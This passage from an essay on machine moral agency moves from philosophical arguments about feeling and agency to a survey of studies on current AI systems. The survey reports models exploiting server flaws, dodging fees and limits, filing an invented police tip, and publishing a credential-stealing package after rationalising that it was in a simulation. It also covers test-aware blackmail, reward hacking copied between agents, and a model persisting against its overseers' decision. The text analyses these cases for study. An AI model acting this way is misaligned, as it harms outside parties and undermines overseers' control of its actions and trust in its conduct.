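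Semler replies that this problem concerns how engineers build machines, not consciousness. That seems right, and the problem affects only some machines. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising a friend's face, yet computers learn to do it from examples. A computer trained this way still runs a program, but we need not conclude that it follows codified moral rules, just as we don't conclude that people derive their moral opinions from physics because their brains obey physical laws. If morality is uncodifiable, engineers cannot make a moral agent by writing rules for it, but they may still be able to train one. Purves and colleagues also suggest that moral judgement may have to feel like something, though Semler complains that they never explain why.

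### Acting on purpose and having moral concepts

Semler replies to all these arguments mainly by asking whether something that feels nothing could have each of the four capacities that moral agency requires.

One requirement for moral agency is the ability to act intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional when beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Beliefs do not seem to need feeling. In Semler's example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, though holding this belief does not feel like anything. Desire is a harder case because wanting something often does involve a feeling, but Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything. According to a popular theory, a state is a desire if its role is to combine with beliefs and produce action. By that standard, the robot could want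 to deliver the painkillers.

The reply works well for belief and fairly well for desire. Its weak point is that Thea wants the marker in order to share what she knows, and Semler concedes that if we keep asking why, we may reach something she would find fulfilling. A critic could say that all wanting ultimately depends on such feelings, so the robot's goals only resemble desires. Semler answers that it is unclear whether the fulfilment is part of the desire or only a possible result of it. Anyone who thinks a company can want a profit already accepts that a desire need not involve feeling, at least in the company itself.

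A moral agent also needs moral concepts. A toddler acts on purpose but has no idea of moral wrongness. Semler points out that we have two ways of thinking about pain, the concept that seems most likely to require feeling. One comes from feeling pain ourselves, and we use the other to think about somebody else's pain. The robot could have the second. It could know that residents in pain want the pain to stop, that they sleep badly and snap at visitors, and that causing pain is bad. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels, but nobody possesses every part of any concept.

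Semler thinks Rodogno's standard is too strict for the same reason. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and even which brain mechanisms are responsible. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist called Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but Semler notes that they all assume she already had the concept.

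This is a strong reply if having a concept means using it correctly. It would be strange to say that a blind woman who can sort ripe tomatoes from green ones has no concept of red. But her device measures the frequency of light, and Rodogno could ask what a machine would measure to detect wrongness. If an act is wrong because it merits guilt or resentment, the machine might have to learn which acts merit them from people who feel these emotions. It could then use the concept well, but only with their help. This dependence might not disqualify it, since children also learn what is wrong largely from other people, although they can later check what they have learned against their own reactions.

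### Responding to reasons and caring about them

Responding to moral reasons takes the three steps Aleks went through on his way home: he noticed the injury, counted it as a reason and acted on it. Véliz thinks an agent can change what it does for a reason only if it feels moved by that reason.

Semler replies that none of the steps depends on feeling. People can learn that someone is in pain by being told, without feeling distress themselves. If a machine believes that helping a stranger is right and wants to do what is right, it acts for a moral reason when it helps. People also make many decisions when they have no particular feeling either way or their feelings are evenly divided, and sometimes they have to resist what they feel. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has suggested that unmanned weapons might behave more ethically than soldiers because fear and frustration would not affect them.

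The reply is convincing about noticing and changing course, which observers can test. Even the zombie standing on the woman's foot could pass the test, if it would have stayed there had she said her foot was numb. The reply is less convincing about counting something as a reason. Semler's example assumes that a machine can want to do what is right, but Véliz denies that anything without feelings could want this in the sense that matters.

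Véliz follows David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anyone to act morally without some passion. Semler replies that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. Some people do the right thing because it is right, or for someone else's sake. But this does not fully answer the objection. A father who runs into the road after his child is not seeking pleasure, yet he may run because he loves the child, and love may be partly a feeling.

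Semler therefore has to rely again on the idea that any state that functions as a desire is a desire. The robot would want the residents to be comfortable if it kept track of their comfort, looked for ways to improve it, and gave up other goals to do so. Semler adds that such a machine might be less selfish than a person, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying desires about itself. This is a coherent account of moral motivation, but whether it describes caring depends on whether caring is more than a pattern of behaviour and reasoning.

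### Moral understanding and two kinds of empathy

The remaining capacity is understanding. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which describes understanding as a set of abilities. A woman who understands why it was wrong to read her friend's diary can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out from similar reasons that it would be wrong to read her friend's messages, and find the right reasons when somebody tells her only that an act was wrong. A person who only followed a moral rulebook could do little of this. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

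The natural objection is that understanding also requires empathy, and philosophers have looked to psychopathy and autism for evidence. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency does not require empathy, because autistic people lack it but still deliberate about right and wrong. Elisa Aaltola later distinguished cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what another person is thinking or feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. Research that Semler cites suggests that people with psychopathy have high cognitive and low affective empathy, while autistic people have the opposite pattern.

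If this is right, Kennett's example does not show that people can be moral agents without any empathy, since autistic people still have affective empathy. Aaltola concludes that this is the kind moral agency requires. A robot that feels nothing could not have it.

Semler offers two other explanations of psychopathy. People with psychopathy may understand morality perfectly well but not be motivated by it, which would still make them moral agents, though bad ones. Or they may fall short of moral agency because they are poor at governing themselves rationally, rather than because they don't share other people's feelings. Either could be true of some of them. The weak automatic response to words such as "murder" that Sinnott-Armstrong described fits the first explanation about as well as it fits Aaltola's.

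Véliz thinks that people with psychopathy are not full moral agents, and cites research in which those who tolerated more pain also tended to be more callous. Feeling less pain may make it harder to take other people's pain seriously. But the correlation could have another cause. Being hard to frighten or upset, for example, might make a person both tolerate more pain and worry less about others.

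The evidence that there are two kinds of empathy is stronger than the evidence about which kind a moral agent needs. The descriptions generalise about groups whose members vary, and psychopathy involves much besides a lack of shared feeling. It would help to study people who had almost no affective empathy but were otherwise ordinary, with normal self-control and concern for their own future. If they kept their promises, noticed when they had hurt someone and made amends, affective empathy would look less important. But even these people would know what pain feels like, and no study of human beings can show what an agent that had never felt anything would understand.

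### Whether some experience is enough

Semler takes this last difficulty seriously, because Véliz requires only a general sense of pleasure and pain, a "kernel" of experience from which a person can work out what other experiences are like. Semler tries to show that this kernel helps less than it seems to. Mel has been sad, but she would be wrong to think she therefore understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly resent the suggestion. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters morally. People also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they cannot imagine being an octopus.

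These examples show that experience of one thing is often not enough for understanding another. But everyone in them is conscious, as Semler acknowledges, so they do not show that a person could understand suffering with no experience at all. Mel's sadness may be a poor guide to depression, but without it her friend's description might mean nothing to her. Similarly, we may have no idea what an octopus's suffering is like, but we do know what suffering is.

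Semler also admits that no existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is "to some extent, speculative". This makes the argument about understanding the weakest of the four. Semler can still ask those who think experience is necessary why knowing *that* pain is bad is not enough, and how knowing what pain feels like helps with the rest of morality, such as seeing why it is unfair to jump a queue.

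The second half of the challenge is harder to meet. Véliz could answer the first half by saying that someone who has never felt pain can only take other people's word that it is bad. A critic might add that every known moral agent is conscious, but this alone gives us little reason to think that moral agency requires consciousness, since every known individual moral agent also has a heartbeat.

Semler's last example is a zombie that has hurt somebody. It knows it did wrong, can explain why, and offers to compensate the victim, much as Acme did when it believed it had polluted the river. Semler sees no good reason to deny that the zombie is responsible just because it does not know what being hurt feels like. Shoemaker would see a reason, because he thinks an angry victim wants the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong done to her. Semler concedes that the argument will not persuade people who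 base responsibility on emotions in this way.

### Feeling as one route or as the only one

Much of this disagreement is about whether other capacities could do what feeling does for a moral agent. Semler is a pluralist about how an agent can become aware of moral considerations, and holds that it matters whether the agent gets the information, not how. A machine without feelings might have to be better at the other ways of getting it to make up for the lack. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa thinks emotional experience plays an important part in moral understanding, but allows that people can reach that understanding in more than one way.

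Feeling seems to serve at least two purposes in humans, and the case for a substitute differs between them. One is to supply information. A nurse who has had kidney stones knows how urgently a patient with them needs relief. But a nurse who hasn't can ask the patient to rate the pain from one to ten, see that he is sweating, and read what other patients have said. The robot could do the same. It might make mistakes when the usual signs are misleading, as when a resident is too proud to complain, but so might the nurse. Researchers could test how well the substitute works by giving the robot cases of this kind that it hadn't seen before.

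The other role of feeling is to make somebody's pain matter to the agent. It is less clear that anything could replace feeling in this role, and no behavioural test could settle the question. A zombie, which behaves as if it had feelings but has none, would by definition pass every such test, so Semler and Véliz could agree about everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it cared.

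Whether a moral agent needs feelings depends on one's theory of morality. *The heart of an AI* argues that present AI cannot develop a moral sense because it lacks emotions such as sympathy. A theory based entirely on felt sympathy would exclude a machine without feelings, while Kant's would not. A pluralist can take a position in between, holding that feeling is what makes suffering matter to an agent but that keeping promises and dividing things fairly depend on norms and reasoning. On this view, a care robot without feelings might be answerable for breaking a promise to a resident but not for being cold to her when she is dying.

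The robot would still have to know when to break a promise because someone was suffering. If it has promised to read to one resident at three o'clock and another falls at five to three, information about her injury may be enough for it to decide correctly. If so, the remaining gap is more about what the decision expresses, such as concern for the injured woman, than about whether the decision is correct. That gap would be smaller than the one Véliz describes, though it might matter a great deal to the woman.

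Feeling may also be a feature of human morality that other kinds could lack. Pengelly (2023), in *The possibilities of machine morality*, argues that some moral concepts depend on human limits. We admire a firefighter who goes back into a burning house because we think it unreasonable to demand that anyone risk so much. If a machine had no fear and no life to lose, it is hard to see what would count as going beyond its duty. Pengelly also doubts that the ways we blame people will carry over to machines, and suggests an idea of responsibility that puts understanding what happened before blame. This might suit the care home's managers, but a resident's family would still not know whether the robot deserved their anger.

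### Agents that nobody can wrong

If a machine without feelings could be a moral agent, it might be one that nobody can wrong. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) explore this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, using toasters to illustrate the philosopher James Moor's four levels of ethical agent. A toaster that burns someone's hand has an ethical impact. A toaster with a warning light has some ethics in its design. An imaginary toaster that turned on the light because it had worked out that it ought to warn people would be an "explicit" ethical agent. A "full" ethical agent would also have consciousness, intentionality and free will.

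Formosa and colleagues think that an explicit ethical agent might have a limited kind of moral agency if it could reason like this about many different and unfamiliar situations. They think the most promising design would combine learning from examples with explicit ethical principles that guide what it learns. Véliz denies that any such intermediate level exists, arguing that only a sentient being could recognise moral problems and respond to them properly.

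Formosa and colleagues suggest that being a moral patient, as opposed to a moral agent, requires conscious experience of one's interests going well or badly. This usually means pleasure or pain, but they would also count a "Vulcan", an imaginary being that feels neither but is consciously aware when something frustrates its aims. A machine without consciousness would lack even that awareness, so it could owe things to others without anyone owing anything to it.

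Floridi and Sanders call an agent that is not a patient "utterly unrealistic", because nothing would be able to affect it. They disagree with Formosa and colleagues mostly because they define a patient more broadly, as anything that others can act upon for good or evil. A visitor who kicks the robot affects it, but on Formosa and colleagues' view she does not wrong it, though she may wrong the care home that owns it.

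Formosa and colleagues explore what would follow if moral agency did not require consciousness, but they do not argue that it doesn't. They write cautiously of "at least the appearance of" moral deliberation, and they doubt that present AI has even the basic agency of a bacterium. They also concede that their view of moral patients has trouble with ecosystems, which feel nothing but which some people think we can wrong.

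An agent of this kind would change how people could sensibly respond to a wrong. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would be a show rather than a punishment, because the robot would not mind. Semler accepts that praising it to make it happy would be equally pointless, but thinks it could still deserve the praise. If so, the residents could blame the robot for a cruel decision, but they could not make it suffer.

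### Decisions that may belong to humans

The same difference may be a reason to keep some decisions away from machines, however well they reason. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, Semler (2025) imagines AI systems that are reliable moral reasoners and genuine moral agents but feel nothing. It may seem that we should have no preference between a human and such a machine for any moral decision. We would have no reason to prefer one human doctor over another if both were equally good at medicine and equally good moral agents, so preferring a human to an equally good machine looks like prejudice in favour of our own species.

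Semler rejects this conclusion, arguing that who makes a moral decision can matter even if humans are no better at making it, because some decisions call for more than moral agency. A human decision-maker can be wronged and can feel emotions, while the machine has at most something that works like an emotion. Semler argues that these differences matter when a decision involves a relationship or certain forms of responsibility.

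Suppose a resident called Ruth can no longer speak, and somebody has to decide whether to stop the treatment that is keeping her alive. The robot might weigh the reasons as well as her daughter would. But the daughter has loved Ruth for fifty years, will have to live with the decision, and can be sorry if she decides badly. Many people would think these facts give the daughter a claim to make the decision, and that the robot has no such claim.

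This argument doesn't assume that humans decide better, so showing that machines make fewer mistakes doesn't refute it. But that also means keeping a decision with a human can do harm, and Ruth would suffer it if her daughter chose worse than the robot would have. The argument is therefore most persuasive where several choices would be reasonable and the people concerned care who makes them. It is weak for a task such as checking whether two drugs are safe together, where Ruth mainly needs the right answer.

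The argument also does not favour every human over every machine. A son who has not visited for twenty years and wants the inheritance is conscious, but he has little of the relationship that gave the daughter her claim. The argument may count against institutions too, and Semler considers what it implies for corporations. If a robot should not decide Ruth's treatment because it cannot care about her, it is not obvious that the company that owns the care home should decide it by policy.

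## What current AI systems show of norms, reasons and commitment

The robot in Ruth's case reasons well about morality only because the thought experiment stipulates it. To find out how close real systems come, researchers have to test several abilities separately. A man may see that it would be wrong to read his sister's letters and read them anyway. He may follow the rules at work only as long as his colleagues do, or break a promise when his boss frowns. Likewise, a machine that gives good moral answers might fail to act on them, to learn norms from a group, or to keep a commitment under pressure.

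Most of the recent evidence concerns large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and then trained further to be useful. Companies now let many of them run code, browse websites and fill in forms, and call the ones that do "agents", whether or not they are moral agents.

### Good answers and moral competence

A leading model will probably give a sensible answer to a moral dilemma. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* recommends putting one to a model, and argues that such systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

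A language model's sensible answer to a moral question can have more than one source. In a *Nature* road map for testing language models, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* explains that performance means giving answers that seem ethical, while competence means understanding why an act is right or wrong.

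The "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate the moral reasoning in its training text without understanding it. Philosophers have written about the runaway trolley for decades, so a model can produce a good paragraph on it, much as a student can recite a memorised essay but struggles when the examiner changes the question. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, which try to make apparent competence break down, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive evidence of competence. A tester could describe a company that publishes a false accusation and then vary the details of the story. A competent judge should consider whether anyone had warned the company that the accusation was false, and should ignore the company's name.

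Moral decisions depend on many considerations, including some that are not moral, whose importance changes with the context. Whether a doctor should give a patient bad news tonight depends on honesty and kindness, but also on whether the laboratory has confirmed the result. A model could reach the right verdict after giving weight to the wrong considerations, so testers can't rely on verdicts alone.

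The road-map's other problem is moral pluralism, since one model serves people with very different moral views. The model has learned from text by utilitarians, Kantians and devout Hindus, and can write like any of them. It might tell a user in Chicago that a widow's diet is her own business, and a user in Bhubaneswar that a widow should not eat fish. It may be sensitive to local values, or it may have no standpoint of its own and go along with whatever the question suggests. Comparing its answers with one society's opinions would not show which.

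UAB, the American university where the road-map's co-author May works, gives the example of a model that decides who receives an organ transplant. Some patients would be unlike any in the model's tests, and its past answers are a poorer guide to new cases if nobody knows what produced them. This is a good reason to look for competence, though a hospital could also learn a lot by testing many more cases.

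Existing tests are not yet good at detecting moral competence. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, they define it in different ways and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. MoralBench, one of these tests, scores models on the six dimensions of moral foundations theory, so doubts about whether "purity" is one thing apply to it too. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that most tests check whether a model's verdicts match people's.

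Hendy, Guyot and colleagues add that in the usual test cases, the morally relevant facts are already picked out. They compared six models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When they buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse. Those models had trouble noticing that something mattered, which was the first thing Aleks had to do on his way home.

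Rewording can also change a model's answer. In 2025 Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas, regardless of phrasing. Such a model would tend to say no when asked whether to report a colleague, and also when asked whether to keep quiet. Human participants did not show this bias. It is a serious failure because the advice depends on wording that has no moral importance. But those models are now well out of date, and the best current ones may do better.

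### A system that deliberates from several theories

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a design that deliberately uses several moral theories. In one example, a care robot's patient, Mr Johnson, has severe cognitive impairment and is fighting off treatment he needs, which endangers him and the people nearby. Sedating him at once would prevent the most immediate harm, but could damage him psychologically and take away his dignity. Respect for his autonomy counts against forcing him. Virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, counts against rough restraint. The robot considers these concerns together and chooses light sedation, gentle physical guidance and calm reassurance.

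Some earlier systems also contained several theories but used a rule to pick one for each decision. Yaacov says these systems amount to monism. Others combine the theories numerically. One, by Dubey and colleagues, scores each possible action from five moral perspectives and adds the scores. Yaacov objects that this system evaluates ways to reach its goal but not whether to pursue it. It might choose the best launch site for a weather balloon even if using any available site would destroy a village's only source of clean water.

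Yaacov also argues that a system should not rely on weights it learned in advance, because deliberation can uncover facts that change what the case is about. The system would map the considerations on each side, look for any it had missed, explore ways to resolve the conflict, and only then weigh what remained. A universal threshold would rule out indefensible positions, and among those that passed, the system could give extra weight to the values of a particular culture or institution. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of Chicago and Bhubaneswar, but somebody would still have to decide whether the rule about widows passes the threshold.

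Because deliberation is slow, it would also train a faster system for emergencies. This resembles Hare's two levels of moral thinking, except that Hare's critical level relies on a single principle. Yaacov offers only a framework, so there are no results to judge it by.

The design is pluralist about principles, because no theory in it derives from the others or always overrides them. But the system would handle duties, consequences and character through one process of reasoning in words, much as one accountant can apply the tax laws of several countries, so the design is not pluralist about capacities. For example, the system could count Mr Johnson's fear as a reason without having a separate capacity for sympathy.

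An engineer could also do the reverse and build a robot with several capacities but one principle. It might have separate components for recognising distress, learning local rules and planning, all serving the single aim of maximising welfare. Neither design would guarantee that the robot did what it had concluded it should do.

### Judging an act wrong and doing it anyway

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that the company's Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all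 internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the server belonged to a university, that a state agency charged the fee, and that the form was a police department's tip form, which Claude filled in with made-up information. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations for now.

According to a summary on the PyTorch Korea forum (2026), Anthropic classes most of these cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of them. Unclear instructions partly excuse the behaviour, since a new employee might not realise that a shortened link breaks a rule. But nobody should need to be told not to send the police an invented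 tip.

Rijo points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. It therefore shows that Claude models sometimes do such things, but not how often. It also doesn't show whether the models acted against their own judgement, since a model that avoids a fee may never have considered whether doing so was wrong.

A more serious incident provides better evidence of that. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. The Decoder reports that in one case Mythos 5 considered publishing a harmful software package on PyPI, a public code library. It wrote in its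 reasoning that this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation and published the package, which stole a security company's credentials.

An honest and reasonable mistake about being in a simulation would be a good excuse, like mistaking someone else's bag for your own. Mythos 5 had been told that it was in a simulation, but part of its evidence was that the calendar showed 2026, which was the correct year. According to Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively so that it can continue its task. Hare worried that people under pressure would do much the same. A research model in another incident also believed at first that the internet was simulated, but it changed its mind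 when it recognised a real company's name, and then treated the company as off limits.

Such incidents are rare overall but common in some situations. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. But Security Affairs reports that when Anthropic recreated the scenarios, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 31 to 33 percent of the time, down from 82 percent. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

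Models sometimes behave better when they believe a situation is unreal. In a 2025 study, Anthropic placed models in simulated companies where they could protect themselves or their goals through blackmail or leaks. In one version, Claude first had to decide whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in about 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it said it was being tested. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. The result is still a problem for evaluating moral conduct, since a model may behave well in a test partly because it recognises the test.

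### What AI agents learn from a teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied whether AI agents pick up rule-breaking from one another. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for checking its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program would fail it. Agents had instructions not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the expected wrong answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

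Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model. When working alone, 7 percent of luna agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous work, which labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

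Agents were influenced by the label marking a cheat as accepted, as well as by its code. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. Agents could also start cheating without an example. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and no such sentence. Many agents cited acceptance in their written reasoning as the reason to copy. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, just as people are more willing to break a rule when they see others break it with approval.

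Vaid also considers the simpler explanation that a teammate's cheat shows an agent how to pass. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Even an unattributed snippet of cheating code raised the number of lone agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

A norm involves more than permission, because members of a group also expect one another to follow it. From the label "accepted", an agent can learn that the group tolerates the cheat and that the cheat works. The second fact would matter to an agent that only wanted to pass. The vervet monkeys that switched to the local colour of corn raised the same difficulty.

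One of Vaid's variations, which added a note admitting that the test was faulty, helps separate the two explanations. The cheat worked just as well with the note, but copying fell from 86 to 44 percent in gpt-4.1 and from 61 to 32 percent in gpt-5.6-terra. In luna it fell only from 95 to 81 percent. The first two models, at least, seem to have responded to more than whether the cheat would work. The note may have made it clearer that reporting the fault was an acceptable way to finish.

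Someone who has internalised a norm also keeps following it when the group is out of sight. Vaid tested this by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated if their first record had contained an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if it had been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and no "accepted" labels. On the first problem, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

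The cheating agents also did little to recruit others. When a planted cheater recommended its method in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. The agents had probably learned what this system would let through, which is more than a pattern in code but less than a norm. A better test would give agents a record of the group approving of a practice that no longer helped anyone to pass. An agent that kept up the practice anyway would look more like a person following a custom.

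AI agents respond to reminders of a rule. In the same chat experiment, an honest agent's warning cut the number of cheats to 18 of 84. In another, cheating fell from 61 of 80 agents to 12 after one warning and to 2 after a second. But when the system had already accepted the cheat, 82 percent still cheated after a warning, compared with 20 percent after the same warning about an unlabelled cheat. Vaid planted these warnings, so they show how agents react to enforcement but not whether agents would enforce a rule themselves.

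In a Google DeepMind study, some AI agents objected when others cheated. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent in a group working on mathematical proofs found it could redefine the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true. Other agents found the trick in a shared library where the platform saved accepted proofs. According to the technology site tbreak, the group "solved" its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes, but about 24 percent of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the fake proofs, warned others, filed complaints and proposed stricter checks, but had no tools to stop the cheating.

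This looks more like third-party enforcement than anything the chimpanzees did with the trapdoor. The agents' training text contains many complaints about cheats, so the agents may have been reproducing a familiar human response. But a complaint filed during real work is better evidence than an essay on honesty, because the agent applied the rule without anyone asking its opinion.

### Holding to a commitment under pressure

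Models differ greatly in how well they resist copying teammates' cheats. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it could see an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the problem, so it wasn't honest just because it couldn't work out how to cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

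Pressure can also come from someone in authority. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports a simulation in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude raised the problem, but a simulated Dario Amodei, the chief executive, reviewed the evidence and rejected its concerns. Claude persisted, helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up, and coached her in whistleblowing. Anthropic said the study showed clear misaligned behaviour.

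Many people would praise a human employee for this. Whether Claude kept or broke a commitment depends on whether it should have been more committed to raising the danger or to accepting its overseers' decisions. Ross would say that both considerations count and that someone has to weigh them. Either way, the simulation shows that Claude can be stubborn, which is not always a virtue. Claude was also stubborn when it got around the state agency's fee.

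Joseph Keshet, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that a language model has no commitments. Keshet starts from the claim that a morally responsible agent must be able to commit itself, meaning that its actions express a stance it can justify or disown. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure is not to blame, because the movement expresses no such stance.

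Commitment in turn requires what Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, which is having thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if the yard is empty. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is broken rather than mistaken, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. An agent must also be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet holds that language models can do neither. They calculate how probable each next word is and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities, and people supply the meaning. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with the humans and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems.

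Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but a model's choices, if it makes any, need not happen in the draw. An engineer can set a model always to take the most probable word, and it will still produce reasons and act on them. The dispute therefore has to be about the calculation that comes before a word is picked.

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, including its causes and effects, rather than by what it is made of. On this view, a commitment could be any state that guides later conduct, resists pressure and leads to amends after a lapse. Keshet replies that a system can match human behaviour without its states meaning anything to it. This objection works against views that consider only behaviour, but functionalists also consider a system's internal organisation. Keshet accepts that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so describing a model's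 mechanism is not enough to rule it out, since a description of neurons firing wouldn't mention meaning either.

Vaid offers a small piece of evidence about internal states, using a detector trained to recognise the activity inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, when instructions say that cheating is permitted. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), runs with an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and runs with the same cheat unlabelled scored 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. But a functionalist would want more evidence of this type, because it could connect a model's internal state to what the model then does.

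Keshet also claims that language models do not respond to reasons at all. This seems too strong, since gpt-4.1 cheated about half as often after the note explained that the test was faulty. This result will not persuade someone who thinks a system responds to a reason only if the reason means something to it, much as Véliz is not persuaded that a zombie can care about pain.

Keshet's best point is that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. People do this too, but a friend who heard both statements can hold them to what they said. Separate conversations with a language model often share no memory, so nothing the model says in one binds it in the other. This is consistent with Vaid's finding that fresh agents hardly continued their predecessors' cheating.

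The effects of training carry over between conversations and probably explain why Opus 5.5 was so reliably honest. A stable trait is different from a commitment, though. A woman may be punctual by nature, but once she promises to meet someone at the station at six, she owes that person an explanation if she is late. A system with lasting memory might come closer to making commitments. Researchers could test whether it kept a promise from last month after doing so had become burdensome, and how it responded if it broke the promise.

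### A capacity profile for current systems

The evidence in the table comes from different models, so no single system has exactly this profile. The gap between luna and Opus 5.5 is so large that a single score for how well "language models" follow norms would be misleading.

| Capacity | Current state | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judging standard written cases | Good | Models generally did better than ordinary people (Hendy and colleagues) |
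| Noticing what matters | Uneven | Several models did worse than people when irrelevant details hid the important facts (Hendy and colleagues) |
| Giving the same verdict after rewording | Poor in older models, uncertain in the newest | Most models leaned towards "no" however the question was phrased (Cheung, Maier and Lieder) |
| Acting on a judgement | Unreliable but improving | Mythos 5 published a package after judging it wrong (The Decoder); severe harm in recreated scenarios fell from 82 to about 31–33 percent (Security Affairs) |
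| Learning a group's norms | Partial | Accepted cheats spread quickly, but the habit largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over (Vaid) |
| Enforcing norms | Present in some agents | About 24 percent of DeepMind's agents acted as whistleblowers (tbreak) |
| Keeping to a rule under peer pressure | Depends on the model | With an accepted cheat in view, 94 percent of luna agents cheated in one experiment, and Opus 5.5 never did (Vaid) |
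| Keeping a commitment over time | Not established | Statements in one conversation need not bind the next (Keshet); the experiments did not test promises over weeks or months |
| Feeling concern for others | Not established | These studies measured answers and conduct, which a system without feelings could also produce |
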